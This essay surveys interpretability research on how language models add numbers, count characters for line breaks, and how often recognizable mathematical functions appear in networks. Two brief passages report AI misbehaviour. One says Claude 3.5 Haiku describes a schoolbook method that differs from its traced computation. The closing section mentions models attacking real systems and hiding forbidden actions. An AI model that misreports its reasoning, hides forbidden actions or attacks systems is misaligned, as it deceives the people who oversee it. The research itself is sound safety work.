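Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, further trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on sums of two numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.74% of new sums correctly. To see how the model reached its answers, they applied its output weights to the activity at earlier layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the answers this produced were usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

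They then took the Fourier transform of the scores that each layer adds. Short waves that repeat about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers stood out. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers has the same value for all numbers with the same last digit, and one that repeats every 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. There were also long waves, which raise the scores of numbers of roughly the right size. For 15 + 93, the five largest waves add up to a curve that peaks at 108.

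Zhou and colleagues removed the long or short waves from the attention layers, the neuron layers or both. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

| Waves removed | From attention | From neurons | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The neuron layers mainly supply the rough size of the answer, and attention supplies most of the information about remainders. The model's errors fit this division. Removing long waves from the neuron layers made answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit right. Removing short waves from attention made answers wrong by less than 6. These tests show that the model needs both kinds of wave, but they don't show that the waves are enough or how the model computes them.

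GPT-J and Phi-2 had similar waves without any extra training on sums. Their errors were multiples of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights are not public, the figure was 100%. This is weak evidence that the closed models have waves, because forgetting to carry a 1 also gives an error that is a multiple of 10.

The waves seem to come from training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model with GPT-2-XL's architecture only on addition, it had no short waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small, a smaller model, reached 54% when trained from scratch and 100% when it started with number embeddings from a model trained on text.

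*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports waves in the number representations of every language model it covers, but only some combinations of data, model design, tokenizer and training method produce representations in which a simple linear test can separate numbers by their remainders. A spike in a Fourier transform, which indicates such a wave, therefore doesn't show that the model can easily use it. In models trained only on addition, how the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether waves appear.

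### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. According to the formula, a model's internal activity for the number a is a weighted combination of

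a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Here, four circles share one line.

On the period-10 circle, 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the period-100 circle, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their total of 342 is the position of 95. All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle. The model needs the line, or some other measure of size, to distinguish them.

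The helix's periods match the decimal system and recur across models, whereas the modulo-113 network's frequencies vary from one training run to the next. The number labels are also less arbitrary in a language model, because it uses its token for 36 in prices, dates and page numbers as well as in sums. Any relabeling of the numbers would have to fit all those uses.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it one sum and inserted activity for another. For example, one could run the model on 20 + 59, replace its activity for 20 with the formula's values for 36, and measure how much the score for 95 rises. This table shows the average rise at the best layer:

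| What replaces the activity for the first number | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The model's real activity | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activity varies most | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix restores 86% of the effect of the real activity. It does better than the nine directions of greatest variation, even though those capture more of the activity overall. The helix therefore seems to isolate what the model uses for addition. A polynomial with as many terms does less than half as well. The helix also worked for numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark left out when fitting it, and it stopped working when they scrambled the order of the numbers. These two results rule out the concern that the formula is so flexible it could fit anything.

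The helix doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers. It restores 95% of the effect when the task is to subtract 23, but only 66% when the task is to multiply by 1.5. The nine directions of greatest variation restore 85% on the multiplication task.

### The missing step in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition through three stages in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the equals sign. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers.

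About 1% of the model's neurons are enough to get 80% of the sums right. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with combinations of waves and straight lines in a, b and a + b, the model kept about three-quarters of that performance, which would mean getting about 60% of the sums right. The modulo-113 network lost no accuracy when Nanda and colleagues replaced most of its neurons with formulas.

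Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the models use the clock algorithm, mainly because of the helix for a + b. But a pizza circuit also produces waves in a + b, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that distinguishes the two. Their evidence supports the claim that GPT-J combines angles, but it doesn't show that it does so by multiplying sines and cosines.

The evidence is weaker for Llama, the most accurate of the three models. The helix for a + b has less effect on Llama's answers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model also uses other methods. One possible reason is that Llama has gated neurons, which multiply two signals. These neurons could make a clock easier to build, but they also make many other methods possible.

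The wave account explains GPT-J's mistakes well. When the model gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the scores the model gives to possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. The scores also tend to decrease overall as the numbers get larger, which explains why low answers are more common. They found no significant difference in how often answers were 10 too low when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which is evidence against the model simply forgetting to carry.

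A model may use circles rather than a line to add numbers because small errors in position on a line are enough to change the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's number representations (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% of them right. On the period-10 circle, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, so small errors are less likely to change the last digit.

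### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a very different conclusion about some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that language models do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, which they call a bag of heuristics, rather than by memorizing every sum or following a single algorithm.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" studies addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. It first identifies the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic, which account for 96% of the model's performance on the paper's measure. Within these parts, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers are enough to get the answers right. The paper then plots when each neuron responds. For 226 − 68, one of the active neurons responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when an input is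 even or when the answer has a certain remainder when divided by some number. Each raises the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. This is good evidence that the matched rules describe what the neurons do. The 91% is less impressive, because a neuron counts as following a rule if the overlap between the problems that activate it and the problems the rule covers exceeds a threshold of 0.6, and because people drew up the list of rules after looking at the neurons.

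The rules don't predict the model's mistakes very well. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected that it might fail on problems that too few rules cover. The neurons did give the right answer slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues call the wave account "only a partial view". But a neuron that reads a wave can look exactly like a neuron that follows a rule. Suppose a neuron with ReLU receives

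cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) − 0.85

If the sum ends in 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron outputs 0.15. If it ends in 4 or 6, the cosine is 0.81, so the total is negative and the neuron outputs 0. All other endings give a lower total, so the output is also 0. Researchers could correctly describe this neuron either as a wave with a cut-off or as the rule "the sum ends in 5".

The same is true of a group of neurons. Ten neurons like this one, one for each last digit, would form a small bag of heuristics that also computes addition modulo 10. The modulo-113 network could also be called a bag of heuristics, since each of its neurons responds to certain ranges of inputs, but that description would leave out how the neurons work together.

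*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds digits, even though the model reads a three-digit number as one token. Many of the neurons that best distinguish the digits follow patterns like those Nikankin and colleagues describe, so the heuristics may be the behaviour of individual neurons within digit circuits. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from a small sample of neurons. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that exact and heuristic computations can also coexist in one model. In its own experiments on comparing quantities with units, a combination of heuristics described the models' behaviour better than the alternatives.

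Researchers still disagree about how well organized the neurons are. If the neurons form a helix, one short formula should describe thousands of them and predict how they combine, whereas a loose bag of heuristics would need a separate description for each neuron. In GPT-J, the formula preserves about three-quarters of the selected neurons' performance, which is more than a loose bag would allow but less than a complete algorithm would achieve. How organized the neurons are could also differ between models, since Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J but Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on a Llama model. The helix account covers addition much better than multiplication, while the heuristics account covers all four operations.

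### Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because individual neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a replacement for the neurons made of 30 million features, units that each tend to respond to one recognizable pattern. They then traced which features influenced one another as the model answered a question.

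For 36 + 59, the features form two paths. One path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produces an estimate near 92. The other path handles last digits. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

This method gives the right answer if the rough estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate is off by slightly more than 5, the answer is wrong by exactly 10, which is the most common error in GPT-J. The two paths also resemble the long and short waves in GPT-2-XL. The last-digit path looks more like a memorized table of one-digit sums than like rotations, but here too both descriptions could be true, because waves in a and b with a period of 10 and a suitable cut-off can produce a feature that responds only when the numbers end in 6 and 9.

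When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But when they traced the model's answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of which function it computes.

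### One adder for many tasks

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end of a measurement that began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

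That swap is better evidence than ablation alone, because the researchers could predict which digit should appear. It resembles the experiment that moved one number's point on a circle in the modulo-113 network. However, Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes. They don't report what share of the model's additions the two paths explain.

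Llama 3.1 8B also reuses its base-10 addition mechanism to reason about cyclic concepts, according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). As *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the finding, the model turns months, weekdays and hours into ordinary numbers and adds them all with the same mechanism. To find the month four months after October, for example, it would compute 10 + 4 rather than use a circle of 12 places. A theorist who knew about the modulo-113 network might well have wrongly guessed that the model used the circle, because it fits the task perfectly.

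*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that a shared circuit of this kind gives people a reason to trust the model on additions they haven't tested, as long as the circuit still controls the answers.

### Counting characters in a line

Many texts, such as old emails and computer code, have a maximum line width. A model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends, but its input is tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

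In their main example, the lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line, and it gives that choice a probability of 0.79. The familiar function here is a subtraction followed by a comparison:

start a new line if (line width − characters so far) < length of the next word

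The model represents the character count across several dimensions rather than as a single quantity. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, which looks like a helix from some angles. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation. When they replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count, the model's prediction about whether to start a new line changed. Removing these dimensions had little effect on the model's predictions except where the text called for a new line.

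The curve lets the model compare the character count with the line width by rotation, which a straight line doesn't, although a straight line also predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Each head then responds strongly when the line of text is nearly full, whatever its width. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets, much as the modulo-113 network combines several frequencies.

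Late in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues tested this boundary on real text, it ranked a place where a new line belongs above one where it doesn't about 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91).

Attention heads estimate the character count by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then adjusting for long and short words. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

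They also used the mechanism to predict mistakes. Some of the counting heads attend to the symbols @@ in files that list changes to computer code, where a count may need to start from those symbols. Inserting @@ into the aluminum example diverted the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a new line, even though it did not make the line longer. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones were mainly related to code or separators. Egan's account requires mistakes like this, for which there is independent evidence of what disturbed the system.

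### Five cases and five tests

The table applies the five tests to these cases:

| Case | Causal mapping | Prior understanding | New cases | Right and wrong outputs | Link to the capacity | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves in GPT-2-XL (Zhou and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| Helix in GPT-J (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Mostly, one step missing | Yes | Yes, below 100 | Yes | Yes | 86% for one input, about 75% for neurons |
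| Heuristics in Llama 3 8B (Nikankin and colleagues) | Yes | Single rules only | Weakly | Weakly | Partly | No familiar function for the whole |
| Two paths in Claude (Lindsey and colleagues) | Yes, where traced | Mainly the last digit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| Line breaks in Claude (Gurnee and colleagues) | Yes | Yes for subtraction, less for the curve | Yes | Yes, clearly | Yes | AUC of 0.91 for the final comparison |

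The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the cases.

The link between the function and the capacity is more interesting here than in the modulo-113 network because it depends on a fact about the world, as in Egan's example of edges. Subtracting one character count from another helps a model predict text because people and programs wrap lines at a fixed width, though there are exceptions, such as documents whose line width changes partway through.

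Prior understanding helped less in finding these functions than Egan's examples might suggest. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for a character count directly and made little progress, because they didn't know to separate the count from the line width or where in the text the model stores the width. They needed a method that finds features without researchers specifying them in advance, and could recognize the subtraction once they had those features.

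The heuristics account gains the least from prior understanding of the mathematics. A single rule, such as "the answer is between 150 and 180", is easy to understand, but no theorem describes what thousands of such rules do together. The account may still be correct about the causes, in which case it would, in Egan's terms, describe the algorithms and structures without offering a familiar function beyond addition.

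### Longer numbers and wider lines

School addition works for numbers of any length, but the evidence for the helix comes from numbers below 100. In GPT-J the pattern breaks at 100, where the main direction of variation jumps. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different space. Other models split numbers into several tokens. Gemma 2 9B, for example, reads one digit at a time, so it needs a further method to combine them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) restricts its arithmetic tests to Llama 3.1 8B partly because Qwen2.5-7B lacks single tokens for most two- and three-digit numbers.

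*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tests longer numbers directly. The philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means addition, rather than another rule that gives the same answer for every sum the person has done so far. The study finds a similar gap in a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic. The last digits of both inputs are easy to read from the model's internal activity, but the last digit of the sum is almost absent. Even with better internal representations of numbers, accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits. The tests don't fully separate failures in reading long numbers from failures in adding them.

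That result limits the argument for trusting a shared addition circuit. Even if the circuit works for months, hours and prices, the model may fail on sums with more digits because it cannot apply the circuit to them.

A network can learn to carry if its training requires it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the model represents the amount to carry into the next digit, with the possible amounts arranged along a ring. The study suggests that large language models lack a systematic carry because their training data never required one.

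Larger models may switch methods as numbers get longer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a formula to predict how accuracy falls with length. The formula worked for DeepSeek and Gemini Flash but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. When the researchers made Gemini Pro follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the formula worked for it too. They infer that Gemini Pro normally uses different algorithms for different lengths. This evidence comes only from the model's answers, so it can't show what those algorithms are, but it suggests that a function found in short sums may not explain long ones.

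Counting characters raises the same problem. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a model's activity with an ideal helix for character counts from 20 to 300 and finds that the helix explains only 18% of the variation. Removing the helix has little effect at the line widths used in training, though the damage grows as the lines get wider. Training the model further on line breaks left the fit almost unchanged, at 19%, and the model then misplaced breaks by an average of 4.6 characters. Training it to match the helix raised the fit to 34%, but the average error was larger, at 7.3 characters.

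## How rare recognizable functions are

Researchers have found textbook functions in language models that add numbers and break lines, but we can't infer from these successes how often such functions occur. Suppose textbook functions explain 5% of the behaviours researchers investigate, and researchers publish only when they find one. A thousand investigations would then lead to 50 papers, each reporting a textbook function, and their readers could easily conclude that networks usually work this way.

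### What a count would need

How rare recognizable functions are can depend heavily on what we count. Addition in GPT-J is at least mostly a success if we count behaviours, but if we count neurons, the discovery covers only the roughly 1% that do most of the adding. Researchers also talk about finding "mechanisms" and "features", but Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that interpretability researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, and list the definition of a feature as an open problem.

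A count also needs a threshold for how well a function has to fit. The clock formula explains 81% of the variance in the scores of a plain pizza circuit, so with a threshold of 80%, every such circuit would be counted as a clock circuit.

The count also depends on which functions researchers look for. If they had looked only for waves across the numbers in their usual order, they would have missed the waves in the network that multiplies modulo 113, which appear only when the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithms. But a very long list of functions will include some that fit by chance, so a function that matches must also predict new cases.

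Finally, researchers have to choose the networks, behaviours and inputs before they know which ones will give good results. The choice of inputs is easy to overlook, but a function that fits on ordinary text may not fit in unexpected situations. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the original reasons for studying language models was to anticipate problems in such situations.

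Nobody appears to have published a count that meets all these conditions. The available evidence consists of a few well-studied cases outside arithmetic, one study with a clear denominator, and some estimates of how much of a large model people can interpret.

### Cases outside arithmetic

The oldest examples come from vision. Many image classifiers begin by sliding small filters across the picture. After training, many of these filters look like a wave inside a bell curve, which is called a Gabor function:

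exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) cos(2πx/λ + φ)

Here σ sets the size of the filter, λ the spacing of the wave and φ its position. The filter responds most strongly to edges or stripes at one angle. Neuroscientists had long used this function to describe cells in the visual cortex, and Simon and colleagues mention edge-selective cells as a case where predictions from neuroscience hold "suspiciously well" in deep learning. Marr's theory uses a different function, the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which responds equally to edges at every angle. Researchers still disagree about how closely artificial vision networks match the brain. The filters also explain only the first step in recognizing a picture.

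Later steps are harder to describe mathematically. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that respond to curves at particular angles. They later wrote the weights for a set of curve detectors by hand, which is good evidence that they understood how the neurons work. But saying that a neuron responds to curves describes it by what is in the picture, which in Egan's terms is closer to cognitive content than to a mathematical function.

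A better candidate for a textbook function comes from transformers that learn from examples in their input. The input contains pairs of numbers, such as 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, followed by a new number, and the network has to continue the pattern. One way to do this is to fit a line y = wx by gradient descent. Starting from w = 0, a single step with learning rate η gives

w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …)

so the prediction for a new input x is

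η(y₁x₁x + y₂x₂x + …)

This is a sum of the earlier answers y₁, y₂ and so on, each weighted by the product of its input and the new input. A simplified attention layer computes a sum of this form, so one layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. With the two pairs above and η = 0.1, successive steps give w = 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that small transformers trained on this kind of task behave much as if they were taking such steps. Deqing Fu and colleagues argued that deeper transformers improve from layer to layer more like Newton's method, which approaches the answer much faster. This is the clock and pizza problem again, since two familiar procedures can produce similar predictions. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues argued that the evidence doesn't apply to language models trained on ordinary text.

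Belief updating is another familiar procedure. Suppose a machine tosses one of two hidden coins, a fair one and a bent one that lands heads 80% of the time. After each toss, there is a 10% chance that it swaps coins. Someone who starts undecided and sees heads should raise the probability of the bent coin from 0.5 to 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62. Allowing for a possible swap lowers it to 0.59. The best prediction of the next toss depends only on this number. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from hidden processes of this kind and found that a linear map could recover these probabilities from the networks' activity, even when the possible beliefs formed a fractal pattern.

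Simon and colleagues cite this work as a case where the link between the structure of the data and what the network learned is unusually clear. A linear map shows that the network contains the probabilities, but not how it calculates them. A person would update them after each toss, whereas attention processes earlier positions in parallel. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues concluded that the networks use a constrained version of the update that suits this parallel processing.

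The claim that has weakened most concerns grid cells, which are cells in the brains of rats and other mammals that fire when the animal reaches any of a set of places arranged in a triangular grid. Adding three waves at 60 degrees to one another produces such a grid. In 2018, two groups trained networks to track their position from their own movements, and units with grid-like patterns appeared. Many people took this as a sign that grids are a natural solution to the problem. In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues trained large numbers of such networks with different settings and found that the grids depended heavily on particular design choices, including how the trainers encoded the target positions. Networks could learn to track their position without developing grids. The 2018 studies had found a recognizable function, but they made it seem to appear more readily than it does.

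### Sixty-two small networks

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) come closer to a count. They trained small recurrent networks on 62 tasks and tried to turn each network into a Python program automatically. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest network that made no mistakes, simplified its weights, and checked whether its hidden states formed a regular grid or a set of bits. For example, a hidden neuron that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 can be read as holding the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, because each value is 1.5 times one of those numbers, plus 0.2. This check automates the search for what Egan calls an interpretation mapping. Finally, they looked for the shortest formulas connecting the numbers or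 bits.

In the network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. The resulting program carries digits as people do on paper. Michaud and colleagues proved that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

They obtained a fully correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. Grouping the tasks by type shows where the method worked:

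| Type of task | Tasks | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the current item or an earlier one | 7 | 7 |
| Add up all the numbers so far, or the last few | 7 | 7 |
| Apply a logical operation to bits | 4 | 4 |
| Tell whether a count of bits is odd or even | 6 | 4 |
| Add two numbers written in base 2 to base 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Keep a running total modulo 3 to modulo 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Find the smallest, largest or most common number | 5 | 0 |
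| Other | 21 | 8 |

Nearly half the successes are tasks that only repeat or add up numbers. Without those tasks, the success rate falls from 52% to 38% (18 of 48). Even this rate is weak evidence about networks in general, because Michaud and colleagues wrote the task list themselves, favoured tasks that this kind of network should be able to learn, and dropped any task on which no network reached perfect accuracy.

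The failures are just as hard to interpret. All 62 networks did their tasks perfectly, so a failure means only that the method did not recover a program. Some hidden states were too noisy to sort into whole numbers, even though a person could often guess the rule from the resulting table. In the tasks about the most common number, the networks stored quantities that vary continuously, which the method can't handle. It could also miss values arranged in a circle. For example, it would fail if a network placed the five remainders modulo 5 at the corners of a regular pentagon, because no regular grid contains a regular pentagon.

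A correct program isn't always recognizable either. The program for adding the last five numbers included lines such as "next_b = b − c − d − e + x + 480" before the simplification step. Afterward, it stored five numbers and added them up. Both versions give the right answers, but only the simplified one would help a reader who didn't already know the task.

### How much of a large model people can read

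Large models have no list of 62 tasks, so researchers have calculated success rates over other things, such as prompts. Lindsey and colleagues were satisfied with what their method revealed for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That share depends on their own judgement, and many of the insights don't involve a mathematical function.

Other coverage figures measure how well a readable substitute preserves a model's performance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of features that are easier to interpret. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

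Common ways of reporting the results made such losses look small. Suppose a model's loss is 1.94, wiping out its activity at one layer raises the loss to 10, and inserting an autoencoder there raises it to 2.18. By one popular measure, the autoencoder preserves 97% of the model's performance, since it avoids 7.82 of the possible increase of 8.06. But the scaling formula that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022 predicts a loss of 1.94 for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It predicts 2.18 for a model with a tenth of the weights trained on a tenth of the data, which takes a hundredth of the computing power.

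Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If most neurons worked like this, few would compute any single function, recognizable or not.

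In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that this was largely a mistake. In a new version of InceptionV1 with a better design but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things often started by responding to one thing and then expanded to related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

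The figures for language models have changed just as much. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how one treats weak activity and on what counts as "one thing". On weak activity, testingthewaters cites a companion post from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. The OpenAI project and the Qwen audits also used different models and tools, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

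Even if the 90% figure is right, it measures readable concepts, and a model could be almost entirely readable yet contain few recognizable mathematical functions. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to stories of other voyages. People can understand that neuron, but there is no theorem about it, and it wouldn't reasonably count as a recognizable mathematical function.

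### Why they might be rare

Simon and colleagues write that "semantically-meaningful functions resist mathematical characterization". They suggest that doubters try writing down a function that tells dogs from cats using only pixel values, and they say people invented deep learning because such functions are so hard to express. This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will find a textbook function for a whole image classifier or language model, but a weaker reason to doubt that parts of them compute textbook functions, because a network that tells dogs from cats can still begin with Gabor filters.

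Counting descriptions shows the same thing more generally. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that assign a yes or no to each combination. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of text. So fewer than one function in eight million has a description that short, whatever language people use to write it, and almost all functions are therefore unrecognizable.

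Gradient descent doesn't choose functions at random. Simon and colleagues report that many researchers believe training favours simple functions, although nobody has described this preference precisely except in special settings. If those researchers are right, the functions in trained networks will have shorter descriptions than most functions do. Mathematicians may still not have studied them, because a simple function for a network is one that its weights can express easily.

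Another reason for caution is that researchers tend to choose tasks they already know how to solve, so the known cases probably overstate how common familiar functions are. Researchers knew good methods for modular addition, fitting a line, updating beliefs and tracking position before they examined any of the networks, and they needed that knowledge to have some idea of what to look for. The line breaks in Claude are a partial exception because the task arose from predicting ordinary text, but the researchers still picked a task that comes down to counting and subtraction.

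### Why there might be more to find

Networks with different designs often learn similar things. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different designs that produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise, so they must have learned nearly the same function. The internal activity of different networks also tends to become more alike as the networks get larger and better, even when one learns from pictures and the other from text. If many networks share a solution, it can't depend on details particular to one of them, so it may have a simpler description than any single network.

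The image generators offer some support for this. Researchers have made accurate quantitative predictions about their behavior by assuming only that the generators work locally and adapt to geometric structure. The evidence about internal activity is less secure, because a 2026 study found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure of similarity. Networks can also share a function that is unfamiliar. For example, image classifiers share many of their adversarial errors, and no known textbook function describes those errors.

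Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a broader reason for hope, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some range of complexity, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Networks might instead rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a model's behaviour but which people could never grasp, even with good explanations and plenty of time.

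They offer the principle as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true, only that interpretability research can't succeed without at least the weak version. Someone would also have to define "most", which brings back the problems of units and thresholds. Even if the principle is true, recognizable functions could still be rare. People can understand a procedure that fits only one task, as they did with Marcus's parser, and they can understand the *Titanic* neuron without any mathematics.

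The remaining possibility is that mathematicians haven't yet invented the right functions, as happened with the bridges of Königsberg. The theorem that explains them didn't exist until Leonhard Euler worked on the puzzle, and it later became part of a branch of mathematics. Similarly, Simon and colleagues point out that most of the overall statistics of networks don't follow a simple law, or don't seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. The waves in networks that multiply were also hidden until they were plotted this way.

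However, no failed search could count against this possibility, because one can always say that the right mathematics is still missing. The possibility is a good reason not to conclude from a failed search that there is nothing to find, but not a reason to expect a discovery in any particular network. The claim would become testable if new mathematics found in one network correctly predicted the behaviour of others.

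### What research teams now aim for

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems in making advanced AI safe. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the announcement, led the original study of the modulo-113 network.

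Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) says the team's main goal had been "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now prioritizes work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and studying models at other levels of abstraction. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of the reasons Lindsey gives concern urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can rely less on reading what a model writes. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and people need to investigate why.

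These decisions are therefore weak evidence that familiar functions are rare. A team might abandon a search because it expects to find little, or because it needs answers sooner than the search could provide them.

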